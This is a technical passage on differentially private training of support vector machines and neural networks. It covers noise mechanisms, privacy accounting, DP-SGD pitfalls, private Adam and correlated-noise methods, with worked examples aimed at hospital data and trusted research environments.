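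The bound of 2C/n fails for the squared hinge loss, because the slope of this loss has no upper limit. For example, a patient with a score of −9 who should have a positive score contributes a slope of 20. scikit-learn's *Support Vector Machines*, the user guide for the most common Python implementation, notes that its fast linear version, LinearSVC, uses this loss. The intercept, a constant that many SVMs add to every score and that the regulariser often leaves out, is another difficulty. DPpack advises against using an intercept where possible. If one is needed, DPpack can add a column of ones to the data and treat the intercept as an ordinary weight.

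Finally, the regulariser has to curve in every direction. This rules out the sum of absolute weights, which researchers often use when they want the model to use only a few variables.

### Adding noise to the objective

Chaudhuri and colleagues also developed objective perturbation, which adds the noise before training. They write the SVM objective with Λ = 1/C and add one random term:

(1/n) · Σ ℓ(yᵢ · (w·xᵢ)) + (Λ/2)‖w‖² + (1/n) · b·w

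The random vector b tilts the bowl, and the software releases the minimum of the tilted bowl without adding anything further.

The gradient is zero at the minimum, so for a given dataset only one value of b could have produced the released weights. Replacing Jane changes one patient's gradient, which moves the required b by at most 2. If b has a density proportional to e^(−ε′‖b‖/2), the densities at the two values of b differ by a factor of at most e^ε′, which is why the method is private.

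That isn't quite the whole privacy loss, because the patients' data also affect how tightly the bowl curves. In a tightly curved bowl, many different tilts lead to nearly the same weights, which makes those weights more likely. Jane's record can change the curvature by an amount that depends on c, the largest second derivative of the loss. The algorithm therefore sets aside part of ε to cover this and uses the rest for the noise:

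ε′ = ε − 2 · log(1 + c/(nΛ))

The loss needs limited curvature as well as limited slope. Logistic regression meets this condition with a curvature bound of c = 1/4. The hinge loss doesn't meet it because its slope jumps at the corner, so Chaudhuri and colleagues round the corner off over a distance h on either side. One of their rounded versions, the Huber loss, has c = 1/(2h).

Less rounding keeps the result closer to the standard SVM but uses more of the privacy budget ε. With 10,000 patients, Λ = 0.001 and ε = 1, a rounding distance of 0.5 uses 0.19 of the budget, and a distance of 0.1 uses 0.81. A distance of 0.05 would use 1.39, more than the entire budget, so the algorithm adds extra regularisation and keeps half of ε for the noise.

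In experiments, objective perturbation was generally more accurate than output perturbation. Output perturbation must add enough noise for the worst case, in which only the regulariser adds curvature to the objective. In real data, the losses on the training examples usually add curvature in some directions, so the random linear term used in objective perturbation moves the minimum less. The proofs for both methods assume that training reaches the exact minimum, but real solvers stop slightly short of it.

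Choosing C by comparing non-private models trained on the same patients would break the privacy guarantee. Chaudhuri and colleagues instead divide the patients into separate groups and train a model with a different value of C on each. They then select one of the models at random, favouring those that make fewer errors on held-out patients. Each patient's data is used to train only one model, so the ε values do not add up across models. But each model is trained on only a fraction of the data, and Chaudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that the approach needs significantly more data in practice.

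### Replacing the kernel

Rubinstein and colleagues replace the kernel in an SVM with an approximation that does not refer to any training rows. Adding noise to the numbers αᵢ in a kernel SVM would not protect anyone, because the recipient would still need the support vectors to calculate a score. The approximation uses random Fourier features, which Rahimi and Recht devised to speed up training on large datasets. It works for kernels that depend only on the difference between two records, such as the usual exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x‖²).

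The software first draws a number of random vectors ρ, say 1,000, each with one entry per column of the data. For the usual kernel, the entries come from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2γ. For each patient x it then calculates the cosine and sine of ρ·x for every ρ, and divides them all by √1,000. This turns her record into 2,000 new features. Multiplying two patients' features together one by one and adding up the results gives

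(1/1,000) · Σ cos(ρⱼ·(x − x′))

This average is close to K(x, x′). If two records differ by one step in one column and gamma is 3, the true similarity is 0.05, and the average over 1,000 random vectors is typically within about 0.02 of that.

A linear SVM trained on the 2,000 features therefore behaves much like the kernel SVM, but it consists of 2,000 weights and has no support vectors. The software adds Laplace noise to each weight and releases the noisy weights with the random vectors, which contain no information about the patients. The recipient can then calculate a new patient's features and, from them, her score. Each patient's feature vector has a length of exactly 1, because the squares of a sine and cosine add up to 1, so it automatically meets the limit on record length.

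Chaudhuri and colleagues use the same approximation to extend their own methods to kernels.

### How much noise the kernel method needs

For the hinge loss, the Laplace noise on each weight needs a scale of at least

λ = 2^2.5 · C · √d̂ / (ε · n)

where d̂ is the number of random vectors. (The paper itself writes β for the privacy parameter and uses ε for accuracy.) The formula follows from the bound of 4C/n on how far the whole weight vector can move. Laplace noise has to cover the sum of the changes to all 2d̂ weights, which can be √(2d̂) times larger than the distance moved, and 4√2 is 2^2.5.

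With C = 1, 1,000 random vectors and 10,000 patients, λ is 0.0179 at ε = 1 and 0.00179 at ε = 10. Because each patient's feature vector has length 1, the noise in the patient's score has a standard deviation of √2 · λ. At ε = 1 this is 0.025, which looks small.

But C = 1 is an extreme setting in this formula. Each patient can change any score by at most 1/10,000, so all the scores lie between −1 and 1 and no patient gets past the margin. Training therefore gives every patient the same weight, and the SVM only compares a new patient's total similarity to each of the two classes. Rubinstein and colleagues note that C should grow like √n if the SVM is to approach the best possible accuracy as the data grow. For 10,000 patients, that suggests a C of about 100.

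scikit-learn uses a different convention. It multiplies the sum of the losses by C without dividing by n, so its C = 1 corresponds to C = 10,000 in the formula above. The table shows the effect on the noise for 10,000 patients and 1,000 random vectors.

| C in the formula | C in scikit-learn | λ at ε = 1 | λ at ε = 10 | Error in a score at ε = 1 | Error in a score at ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
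| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.018 | 0.0018 | 0.025 | 0.0025 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.8 | 0.18 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 179 | 18 | 253 | 25 |

The errors are standard deviations. The margin's edges are at scores of −1 and 1, so an error of 0.25 would leave most clear predictions unchanged, while an error of 25 would make nearly all of them random. In the last row, adding patients would not reduce the error if scikit-learn's C stayed at 1, because n then cancels out of the formula.

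This matters for SafeSVC, GRAIMATTER's safe wrapper for SVMs. The documentation for SACRO-ML, the package that contains it, lists defaults of C = 1, dhat = 1000 and eps = 10. The setting and function names match Rubinstein and colleagues' notation, but the documentation does not state how C enters the noise. If the wrapper passes C = 1 to scikit-learn and calculates the noise correctly, the last row of the table applies and the model is useless at the default settings. If it passes C = 1 to scikit-learn but also uses C = 1 in the noise formula, the noise is 10,000 times too small for 10,000 patients. Under the formula, ε would then be 100,000 instead of the 10 the user requested. A TRE should check how the code uses C before relying on the guarantee.

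The default for gamma, "scale", also needs checking. In scikit-learn, this setting calculates gamma from the variance of the training data. If SafeSVC does the same and adds no noise, gamma is an exact statistic about the patients, and the strict guarantee does not hold. Fixing gamma in advance would solve this.

A TRE that accepts a small δ can add much less noise by drawing it from a Gaussian distribution, which avoids the factor of √2,000. With δ = 0.00001, ε = 1 and C = 100, the error in a score falls from 2.5 to about 0.15, which turns an unusable model into a plausible one without changing the data or ε.

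### How close a private SVM can be to the ordinary one

Rubinstein and colleagues also prove that no method can be both very private and very close to the ordinary SVM. They call a private method close if, for any dataset, all its scores are probably within a given distance of the ordinary SVM's scores.

For the usual kernel, the proof uses a set of datasets that differ only in one patient's record. That patient belongs to the positive class, and her record lies at one of N points on a circle. The other patients all belong to the negative class and share the same record, at the circle's centre. An ordinary SVM gives a higher score near her record, so its scores reveal which point is hers. A private model that approximates those scores closely enough must reveal it too.

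Suppose the copy is close enough with probability 99%. When the positive patient is at the first point, the method has at most a 1% chance of producing a model that matches any of the other N − 1 points. At least one of those points therefore has a chance of at most 1%/(N − 1). If she really were at that point, the chance would be at least 99%. Differential privacy limits the ratio between these two probabilities to e^ε, so

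ε ≥ log(99 · (N − 1))

The number of points the kernel can tell apart, N, depends on gamma. At gamma = 3, the setting that exposed the Member of Parliament in DARE UK's example, N is 8 and ε has to be at least 6.5. As gamma increases, the kernel becomes more sensitive to small differences and the minimum ε rises without limit. The theorem does not cover gamma = 0.1, the safer setting in that example.

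The theorem applies only if the private scores have to be within C/(4n) of the ordinary ones. With C = 1 and 10,000 patients, this is 0.000025. The noise in the table is far larger even at ε = 10, so the theorem does not restrict such a model. However, C/n is the same as scikit-learn's C. If that is 0.9, the required distance is 0.225 for any number of patients, and no private method with ε below 6.5 can guarantee scores that close to the ordinary SVM's on every dataset. A hospital that wants a private SVM therefore has to accept stronger regularisation than scikit-learn's default, or a model that behaves differently from the ordinary one.

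The theorem concerns reproducing the ordinary SVM's scores on every possible dataset, including very artificial ones. It doesn't rule out accurate private models, because a private model can classify new patients well without matching those scores.

The accuracy guarantee is too weak to be useful in practice. It requires more than a billion random vectors to ensure scores within 0.1 of the ordinary SVM's when C = 1 and the data has six columns. Using more vectors also increases the noise, since λ grows with √d̂. Researchers who use 1,000 vectors have to measure the accuracy on real data.

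### Adding noise during training

A third approach adds noise to the gradients at each step of training. The general method, DP-SGD, first clips each record's gradient to a maximum length. It suits a linear SVM well because the hinge loss already limits the gradients when the records have limited length. The privacy guarantee covers every step, so it holds even if training does not reach the exact minimum, but each step uses some of the privacy budget.

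TensorFlow Privacy, Google's library for private training, also offers a "bolt-on" method for convex losses such as a regularised Huber loss. It runs ordinary SGD and adds noise once, to the final weights. This is output perturbation, but the sensitivity bound applies to the steps SGD takes, so it does not assume that training reaches the exact minimum.

The standard way to handle more than two classes, one-versus-rest, trains a separate SVM to distinguish each class from all the others. With six skin diseases, each patient's record goes into six SVMs, so under basic composition each SVM gets only a sixth of ε. Park, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Multi-Class Support Vector Machine with Differential Privacy*, avoid splitting ε by using an "all-in-one" SVM, which finds the weights for all the classes in a single optimisation. Each record raises the weights for its own class and lowers those for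 others, and the sensitivity is only √2 times that of a two-class SVM, however many classes there are.

They tested one version that adds Gaussian noise to the final weights and others that add it to the gradients. The gradient versions still go through the data many times, and the privacy accounting includes every pass. The table compares their accuracy with that of Rubinstein and colleagues' method in its one-versus-rest form, all with δ = 0.00001. The gradient column is for the version with an adaptive step size.

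| Dataset | Records | Classes | Rubinstein, ε = 1 / 8 | All-in-one, noise on weights, ε = 1 / 8 | All-in-one, noise on gradients, ε = 1 / 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin diseases | 366 | 6 | 24.0% / 85.8% | 71.1% / 92.3% | 90.5% / 97.6% |
| Web pages | 827 | 7 | 19.7% / 59.7% | 59.9% / 77.0% | 69.3% / 76.5% |
| Vehicle outlines | 946 | 4 | 31.2% / 38.6% | 28.1% / 47.8% | 69.6% / 76.6% |
| Spoken letters | 1,560 | 26 | 5.3% / 13.7% | 26.2% / 81.3% | 50.1% / 84.0% |
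| Handwritten digits | 9,298 | 10 | 18.4% / 76.9% | 88.4% / 92.9% | 89.7% / 92.4% |
| Activity sensors | 10,229 | 6 | 57.5% / 91.2% | 88.9% / 89.8% | 92.9% / 95.9% |

At ε = 1, the older method is close to guessing on several datasets, and the all-in-one methods are usually much more accurate. At ε = 8, the gap is much smaller on four datasets and nearly gone on the activity data, but it grows to about 70 percentage points on the spoken letters, which have the most classes. With noise on the weights, the all-in-one SVM is most accurate at ε = 1 on the two largest datasets, while the older method gets only 18.4% right on one of them, the handwritten digits.

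Park and colleagues chose their regularisation from six values of C/n between 0.001 and 1. The two smallest, 0.001 and 0.005, worked best on every dataset. Since C/n is scikit-learn's C, this is good evidence that scikit-learn's default of 1 is a poor choice when noise is added to the weights.

Part of the improvement probably comes from how the older methods divide ε. If one-versus-rest splits ε equally among 26 SVMs, it needs about 18 times as much noise as the all-in-one SVM. But a researcher could treat all 26 sets of weights as one long output and add Gaussian noise to the whole. The sensitivity would then grow with the square root of the number of classes, and one-versus-rest would need only about 3.6 times as much noise.

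The SVM loss contributes less than it appears to in the table. Park and colleagues also used DP-SGD to train a plain linear classifier with the loss that neural networks normally use. This classifier averaged 73.7% over the six datasets at ε = 1, against 77.0% for the adaptive all-in-one SVM. At ε = 8 both averaged about 87%.

The results also depend heavily on the training settings. On the skin disease data at ε = 1, the adaptive version was 90.5% accurate with batches of 128 records and 36.5% accurate with batches of 256. The team searched for good settings at ε = 4 and did not count the search against the privacy budget. A hospital tuning a model on its own patients would have to count that search or choose its settings using public data.

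The weight version may also add too little noise. The team used a min-max scaler, which normally uses each column's smallest and largest values to scale it to between 0 and 1. A skin disease record with 34 columns could still have a length of up to 5.8. Unless the team also rescaled whole records, the noise is too small for the stated ε.

Only one of the six datasets is clinical, and Park and colleagues name healthcare as an area that needs further experiments. Many hospital models, including the one that predicts readmission, have a yes-or-no outcome. The all-in-one formulation has no advantage for these models because a two-class SVM already uses each record in only one model.

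## Private training of neural networks

Adding noise to the finished weights works for an SVM because its loss is shaped like a single bowl, whose lowest point cannot move far when one record changes. The loss of a neural network is not convex. It has many separate valleys, and training ends somewhere in one of them. Removing one record might move the end point a short way along the same valley, but it might also change an early step and lead training into a different valley with completely different weights. Nobody has a useful limit on how far apart the two results could be. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) points out that enough noise to cover the worst case would destroy the model's usefulness.

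Adding noise to the objective fails for the same reason. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) explains that both methods need a convex loss and a solver that reaches its global minimum. Most deep networks meet neither condition.

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) limits each record's influence and adds noise at every training step. Ponomareva and colleagues trace the method to a 2013 algorithm by Song and colleagues for linear classifiers, whose gradients had a known maximum length. Deep networks' gradients have no such maximum, so Abadi and colleagues impose one.

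### One step of DP-SGD

The researcher fixes the number of steps T, the expected batch size B, the learning rate η, the clipping norm R and the noise multiplier σ in advance. The software starts from random weights and repeats these operations T times:

1. Draw a batch, including each of the n records with probability q = B/n, independently of the others.
2. Calculate the gradient gᵢ of each record in the batch separately.
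3. Clip each gradient by multiplying it by min(1, R/‖gᵢ‖). This shortens any gradient longer than R to length R and keeps its direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σR to every entry of the sum.
6. Divide by B, multiply by η, and subtract the result from the parameters.

Suppose a model has two parameters, currently 2 and 1, and a batch contains three patients. The clipping norm is 1.

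| Patient | Gradient | Length | Clipped gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| B | (0.8, −0.6) | 1 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Jane | (−3, 4) | 5 | (−0.6, 0.8) |

The clipped gradients add up to (0.5, 0.6). With σ = 1, the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of 1. If the software draws (0.7, −1.1), the noisy sum is (1.2, −0.5). Dividing by 3 gives (0.4, −0.17), and with a learning rate of 0.1 the parameters move to 1.96 and 1.017.

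Without Jane, the clipped sum would have been (1.1, −0.2), which is a distance of 1 from (0.5, 0.6). Her record can never move the sum by more than 1, however unusual it is. In ordinary SGD, it would have moved the sum by 5 and largely determined the direction of the step.

The noise in this example is larger than the signal and reverses the direction of the second parameter's move. Three patients are far too few for the signal to outweigh the noise. If a batch has 250 patients whose gradients mostly agree, the sum of their gradients can have a length of up to 250, while the noise in each entry stays the same size.

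Researchers often clip gradients in ordinary training too, but, as *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy* notes, they clip the average over the batch. This keeps training stable but gives no useful privacy bound, because a single very large gradient can reverse the average's direction. With a clipping threshold of R, that changes the clipped average by up to 2R, whatever the batch size. If each record's gradient is clipped before averaging, one record can change the average of a batch of B records by at most R/B.

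Clipping distorts the gradient. In the example, it changed the sum from (−1.9, 3.8) to (0.5, 0.6), which points in quite a different direction. A larger R causes less distortion but requires more noise, since the noise is proportional to R. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting R to the median length of the unclipped gradients during training. That median is computed from the patients' data, so a strict guarantee would require adding noise to it or using a value from public data instead.

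The privacy unit is the unit of data whose gradient the software clips. To protect whole patients rather than single admissions, the software can sample patients, add up the gradients from all of each patient's admissions, and clip the total.

### Adding up the cost of many steps

Each step works like the noisy count, but with a long list of numbers instead of a single count. Jane's record can change the sum by at most R, and the noise has a standard deviation of σR, so R cancels out and the privacy of a step depends only on σ. Privacy accounting calculates the total ε and δ over all the steps.

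Her record also affects later steps indirectly, because it changes the parameters at which the software calculates everyone's next gradients. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) shows that with Gaussian noise the accounting can leave out this indirect effect, because the new parameters depend on her record only through noisy sums that the accounting has already covered. For the same reason, the guarantee holds even if the researcher releases the model after every step.

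The simplest case is full-batch training, where every step uses every record. Some steps will produce outputs that are more likely with Jane's record and others will produce outputs that are less likely, so the evidence partly cancels. Basic composition adds up the ε values of the steps, as if the noise turned out badly for her every time. Better accounting methods track the whole distribution of the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability with her record to its probability without it.

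One such method uses the Rényi divergence. It averages the probability ratio after raising it to a power, and a higher power, or order α, gives more weight to large ratios. For Gaussian noise the divergence of order α is α/(2σ²) per step, and the divergences of successive steps simply add up. After T steps the total is α·ρ, where

ρ = T/(2σ²)

*Great but Manageable Expectations* (2019), a set of notes on the mathematics, gives the rule for converting this back to an ordinary guarantee:

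ε = α·ρ + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The rule holds for every α above 1, so the researcher can choose the one that gives the smallest ε. That is α = 1 + √(ln(1/δ)/ρ), and the result is

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ))

For 100 steps with σ = 20 and δ = 0.00001, ρ is 0.125 and ε is about 2.5. Under basic composition, the same training would have an ε of about 28.5, which is the sum of 0.285 for each step when δ is split evenly across the steps.

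When ρ is small, ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. Training for 400 steps instead of 100 raises ε from 2.5 to 5.3. To keep ε at 2.5 over 400 steps, the researcher would have to double σ from 20 to 40.

Private training adds noise to the sum of all the patients' clipped gradients, so averaging divides the noise by the number of patients. With a noise multiplier of 20 and 10,000 patients, the noise in each entry of the average gradient is only 0.002R. The number of entries matters more. For a network with a million weights, the noise across all the entries has a length of about 2R, while the average of the clipped gradients can't be longer than R. This is one reason large networks lose accuracy under private training.

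### How random batches reduce the cost

Most training uses small batches, and Jane's record has no direct effect on a step whose batch doesn't include it. An attacker who doesn't know which batches included her record can't be sure that any given step used it. This uncertainty gives her more privacy, an effect called amplification by sampling.

Let P₁ be the probability of some output when she is in the batch and P₀ the probability when she is not. If a step has a certain ε for people who are known to be in the batch, P₁ is at most e^ε · P₀. When the batch includes her with probability q, the probability of the output is

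(1 − q) · P₀ + q · P₁ ≤ (1 − q + q · e^ε) · P₀

With q = 0.01 and ε = 1, the factor falls from 2.72 to 1.017, which corresponds to an ε of 0.017. With ε = 5, the factor falls from 148 to 2.47, which corresponds to an ε of 0.91. Sampling therefore reduces ε by a larger proportion when each step is already well protected.

Abadi and colleagues calculated the total ε for 10,000 steps (about 100 passes through the data) with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001. Their method, the moments accountant, which is closely related to the Rényi calculation, gave 1.26. The best general composition theorem at the time gave 9.34 for the same training. The table compares their figure with the full-batch formula's result if Jane's batches are not secret.

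| How Jane's record enters the batches | ε |
|---|---|
| It is in every batch | 432 |
| It is in one batch per pass, and the attacker knows which | 15.1 |
| It is in each batch with probability 1%, and the attacker doesn't know which | 1.26 |

All three rows have the same amount of noise. Nearly all the protection in the last row comes from keeping secret which examples are in each batch, which is why *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy* requires cryptographically secure random numbers for the sampling.

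When q is small and σ is well above 1, a handy approximation is

ρ ≈ q²T/(2σ²)

In this example it gives an ε of 1.23. It also helps to explain some conflicting advice about batch size. Solving for σ and dividing the noise by the batch size shows that, for a given ε and number of steps, the noise in the average gradient is about the same whatever the batch size. A larger batch then gives a more reliable gradient without weakening privacy, though each step needs more computation. *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy* recommends large batches, and suggests that full batches may be best if the researcher has enough computing power. Abadi and colleagues found that a batch of about √n records worked best, but they held σ at 4 and trained until the privacy budget ran out, so larger batches left them with fewer steps.

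TensorFlow publishes a complete worked example in its tutorial on private training. It trains a small network on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, with these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Expected batch size | 250 |
| Sampling probability | 0.417% |
| Passes through the data | 3 |
| Steps | 720 |
| Clipping norm | 1.5 |
| Noise multiplier | 1.3 |
| δ | 0.00001 |
| Resulting ε | 0.563 |

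The tutorial's text still gives ε as 1.18, probably from an older version of the accounting tool. If the attacker knew which three batches contained a particular image, the full-batch formula would give an ε of 7.3 for that image.

TensorFlow's *Measure Privacy* suggests that an ε of at most 10 generally needs a noise multiplier of around 0.3 to 0.5, depending on the dataset and the length of training. With so little noise, the guarantee depends almost entirely on the random sampling of batches. With a noise multiplier of 0.4 and the same δ, a single step would have an ε of about 15 for someone known to be in the batch.

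Many programs shuffle the records and work through them in order, although the privacy accounting assumes independent sampling. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, show that shuffling can give substantially weaker privacy than independent sampling. Independent sampling produces batches of varying size, which is awkward for software that expects a fixed size. Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, have since made independent sampling practical for large datasets by spreading the work over many machines.

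### Swapping the optimiser

Papernot (2019) shows that private training with TensorFlow Privacy requires few changes to ordinary training code. A researcher replaces GradientDescentOptimizer with DPGradientDescentGaussianOptimizer, which clips each record's gradient, adds noise and updates the model. The researcher also has to supply the loss as a list with one value per record, because the software cannot recover individual gradients from an average loss.

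The private optimiser has three additional settings: the clipping norm, the noise multiplier and the number of microbatches. The software can save time by splitting a batch into small groups of records, called microbatches, and clipping each group's average gradient instead of each record's gradient. Papernot's example divides a batch of 256 records into 32 groups of 8. The sum then contains 32 clipped gradients instead of 256, so the same noise is much larger relative to the sum.

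Microbatches with more than one record also weaken the guarantee. Removing Jane could reverse her group's average, a vector of length R, so the sum can change by 2R. According to TensorFlow's *tf_privacy.compute_dp_sgd_privacy_statement*, the current accounting function therefore doubles the sensitivity whenever a group has more than one record. The function that produced the tutorial's 0.563 doesn't make this correction. The tutorial didn't need it, because each of its 250 microbatches held a single image, but TensorFlow's *tf_privacy.compute_dp_sgd_privacy* now marks the function as deprecated, partly because it lacks this correction.

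The researcher has to calculate ε from the number of records, the batch size, the number of passes, σ and δ, because the optimiser has no setting for it. Before training, the researcher tries values of σ in the accounting function until it returns the target ε. This search needs no patient data and uses none of the privacy budget.

### Parts of a network that break the guarantee

DP-SGD doesn't work with batch normalisation, a common component that rescales each unit's output using the average and standard deviation over the current batch. This usually makes training faster and more stable, but it also lets Jane's values affect the gradients of everyone else in the batch, so clipping her own gradient no longer limits her influence. In a batch of 250, removing her could in principle change each of the other 249 clipped gradients by up to 2R. With up to R more from her own gradient, the total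 is 499R, while the software adds noise for a change of R. *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) confirms that the usual sensitivity bound fails in this case.

Batch normalisation also leaks information through the saved model file. It normally stores running averages of the batch means and variances for use in later predictions, and no noise is added to them.

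The usual replacement for batch normalisation is group normalisation, which divides a record's values at each layer into groups and rescales them within each group, without using any other record. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025), a review, found that it was the most common choice among medical studies that reported their normalisation. Some studies used no normalisation. Several others did not say what they had done, so a reader cannot tell whether their stated privacy guarantees are valid.

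*Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (2026) notes that if the software rescales the input columns by the patients' own averages, those averages need noise and use some of the privacy budget. Abadi and colleagues used principal component analysis, which summarises many columns in a few, to reduce each image from 784 pixels to 60 numbers. They added noise to that calculation too, and counted it against the privacy budget.

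### Memory and time

Ordinary training software computes the total gradient for a whole batch in one set of matrix operations, which graphics processors do very quickly, and never calculates the gradient for each record. DP-SGD needs the length of each record's gradient before it can add the gradients up. The direct method is to store every gradient, which takes memory proportional to the batch size times the number of parameters, according to *Privacy Enhanced PEFT* (2026).

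A batch of 250 takes about 26 megabytes of memory for the network in TensorFlow's tutorial, which has about 26,000 weights. A network that predicts readmission from a table of 20 measurements would usually need less. With ten million weights, the same batch takes 10 gigabytes, and large language models have billions of weights. Memory is therefore a minor concern for many hospital models but a serious one for models of scans or clinical notes.

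Ghost clipping avoids storing each record's gradient. In a layer that multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, each entry in a record's gradient is one of the layer's inputs times one of the error signals passed back through the network. The gradient's Euclidean norm therefore equals the norm of the inputs times the norm of the error signals. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the software can compute this norm from 2,000 numbers without forming the million-entry gradient. It then goes back through the network a second time with each record's loss multiplied by its clipping factor, and ordinary matrix operations produce the sum of the clipped gradients.

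*Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a "book-keeping" technique that saves time by using one pass instead of two. It makes private training almost as fast and memory-efficient as ordinary training.

Ghost clipping computes the squared length of the full gradient by adding the squared lengths for the separate layers. *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) points out that this assumes the layers' contributions are independent. Some language models use the same matrix to read words in and write them out, so its gradient is the sum of two contributions. If both are (3, 4), the true gradient is (6, 8), with a length of 10, but ghost clipping gives √50, or about 7.1. The software would then clip too little, leaving the gradient 41% longer than the clipping norm and invalidating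 the stated ε.

Long texts are also difficult. A text's gradient is a sum over its tokens (words or parts of words), and ghost clipping has to compare every pair of tokens to find the norm, or size, of that sum. For 4,096 tokens that is nearly 17 million comparisons, while the gradient of a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs has only about a million entries. Existing software can use ghost clipping or compute each text's gradient directly, whichever is more efficient for a given layer. *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (2026) instead estimates the norm from a few random projections, so that in its most favourable settings memory use grows with the length of the text rather than with its square. The privacy analysis has to allow for estimates that are too low.

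### Private Adam

Adam is a popular optimiser that gives each parameter its own step size. It keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another, ν, of the squared gradient. It divides the first average by √ν, so parameters with small gradients get larger steps than they would under SGD.

The standard private version of Adam clips the gradients, adds noise, and then applies the usual Adam update. Everything Adam does with the noisy gradients is post-processing, so ε is the same as for DP-SGD. But Adam squares the noisy gradients to compute ν, so the noise inflates every entry of ν by about (σR/B)².

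Suppose one parameter has a typical gradient of 0.1 and another of 0.001. Ordinary Adam divides each gradient by √ν, an estimate of its typical size, so it scales the second parameter's gradient by 100 times as much as the first's. If the noise in the average gradient has a standard deviation of 0.01, √ν becomes about 0.1005 for the first parameter and 0.01005 for the second, and the ratio falls to 10. As the noise grows, Adam behaves more like plain SGD with momentum.

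Ganesh, McMahan and Thakurta (2025), in *On Design Principles for Private Adaptive Optimizers*, argue that removing the effect of the noise from ν is the wrong goal, whether by subtracting the noise's known variance or by adding separate noise to the gradient and to its square. The optimiser receives noisy gradients, so ignoring the noise can make its steps too large. In a large enough model, the corrected estimates are also negative for a fixed fraction of the parameters.

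On TinyBERT, a small language model with a few million parameters, most of the variants did worse than the standard version, although adding separate noise had clearly helped in a test with a single parameter. The exception was "scale-then-privatize", which divides each record's gradient by √ν from the previous step, clips it, adds the noise, and multiplies by √ν again. Parameters with small gradients therefore receive less noise. The rescaled gradients are clipped and noised in the usual way, so the privacy guarantee doesn't change. The result is promising, but it comes from one small language task, and hospital tables may behave differently.

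*Continual Release Moment Estimation with Differential Privacy* (2025) presents a way to estimate the squared gradients without adding extra noise to the gradients. When neighbouring datasets differ by replacing one record with another, the sum of the gradients changes most if the new gradient is the exact opposite of the old one. Opposite gradients have identical squares, so including the squares, suitably scaled, does not increase the sensitivity. Ganesh and colleagues point out that this advantage disappears when neighbours are instead defined by setting one record's gradient to zero, which is much closer to adding or removing a record. Whether the method is worth using therefore depends on which definition of neighbours a TRE adopts.

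### Correlated noise

DP-SGD adds fresh noise to the gradients at every step. The model after t steps depends on the sum of all the gradients, so it also contains the sum of all the noise, whose standard deviation grows like √t. Correlated-noise methods subtract part of the earlier noise in later steps, so less of it builds up.

In a small example from Ganesh and colleagues, z₁, z₂ and z₃ are independent draws of noise, each with variance 1. The software adds z₁ at the first step, z₂ − 0.5z₁ at the second, and z₃ − 0.5z₂ at the third. The total is 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂ + z₃, which has a variance of 1.5, compared with 3 if the software added an independent draw at each step. After 100 steps, the standard deviation of the total is 5.1 instead of 10.

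This weakens privacy, because an attacker can do the same arithmetic. Adding half of the first noisy gradient to the second removes z₁ and leaves half of Jane's first gradient behind. Her first gradient can therefore be found in later steps too, with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and so on. The square root of the sum of the squared weights, including the original 1, is 1.155. If the training uses each record only once, every draw of noise has to be 15.5% larger to give the same guarantee. The total noise after 100 steps is then 5.9, still well below the 10 of DP-SGD.

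Researchers call the general approach matrix factorisation, because they write the pattern of cancellation as a matrix and search for the one that best balances the noise added at each step against how fast the noise builds up. *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling* (2026) describes DP-SGD as the extreme case with no cancellation, which has the least noise per step and the fastest build-up. DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader) is an earlier method of this kind that adds noise to the running total of the gradients.

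These methods do not need random batches. Ponomareva and colleagues explain that the records can come in any order, provided that each appears only a limited number of times. This suits training on people's phones, where the company cannot control who is online. According to Pillutla and colleagues, Google used correlated noise to train the first production network it announced with a formal guarantee for users' data. A TRE holds all its records in one place and can sample them at random, so it needs this property less, but it would still be useful where the training software can only shuffle the records.

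Memory used to be a serious obstacle. Some early methods for training with several passes through the data had to store the noise from every step, which takes 40 gigabytes for a network with ten million weights and 1,000 steps. Later methods stored as few as four lists of noise. *DP-λCGD* (2026) cancels noise only from the step immediately before, as in the example above, and uses essentially no more memory than DP-SGD. In its experiments, it was more accurate than DP-SGD and competitive with methods that use noise from much earlier steps. *Beyond Square Roots* (2026) extends the technique to noise from several recent steps.

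Other recent work combines correlated noise with random batches to get the benefits of both. This is harder to analyse than DP-SGD because one appearance of Jane's record leaves traces in several steps. If the cancellation pattern spans only b steps, the software can keep a record's appearances at least b steps apart so that their traces do not overlap. *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling* studies this kind of sampling. *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (2026) provides privacy accounting for another scheme, which assigns records to steps at random.

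Choosing the best noise pattern remains partly guesswork. Researchers usually pick the one that minimises total noise over training, but *DP-λCGD* notes that this does not reliably predict which model will be most accurate. With Adam, a parameter's step size can also change between two steps, and then the noise that the software subtracts no longer matches the noise it added earlier. Ganesh and colleagues argue that scale-then-privatize largely avoids this, because it keeps the noise in the actual updates at about the same size for every parameter throughout training.

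## How software makes private training the default

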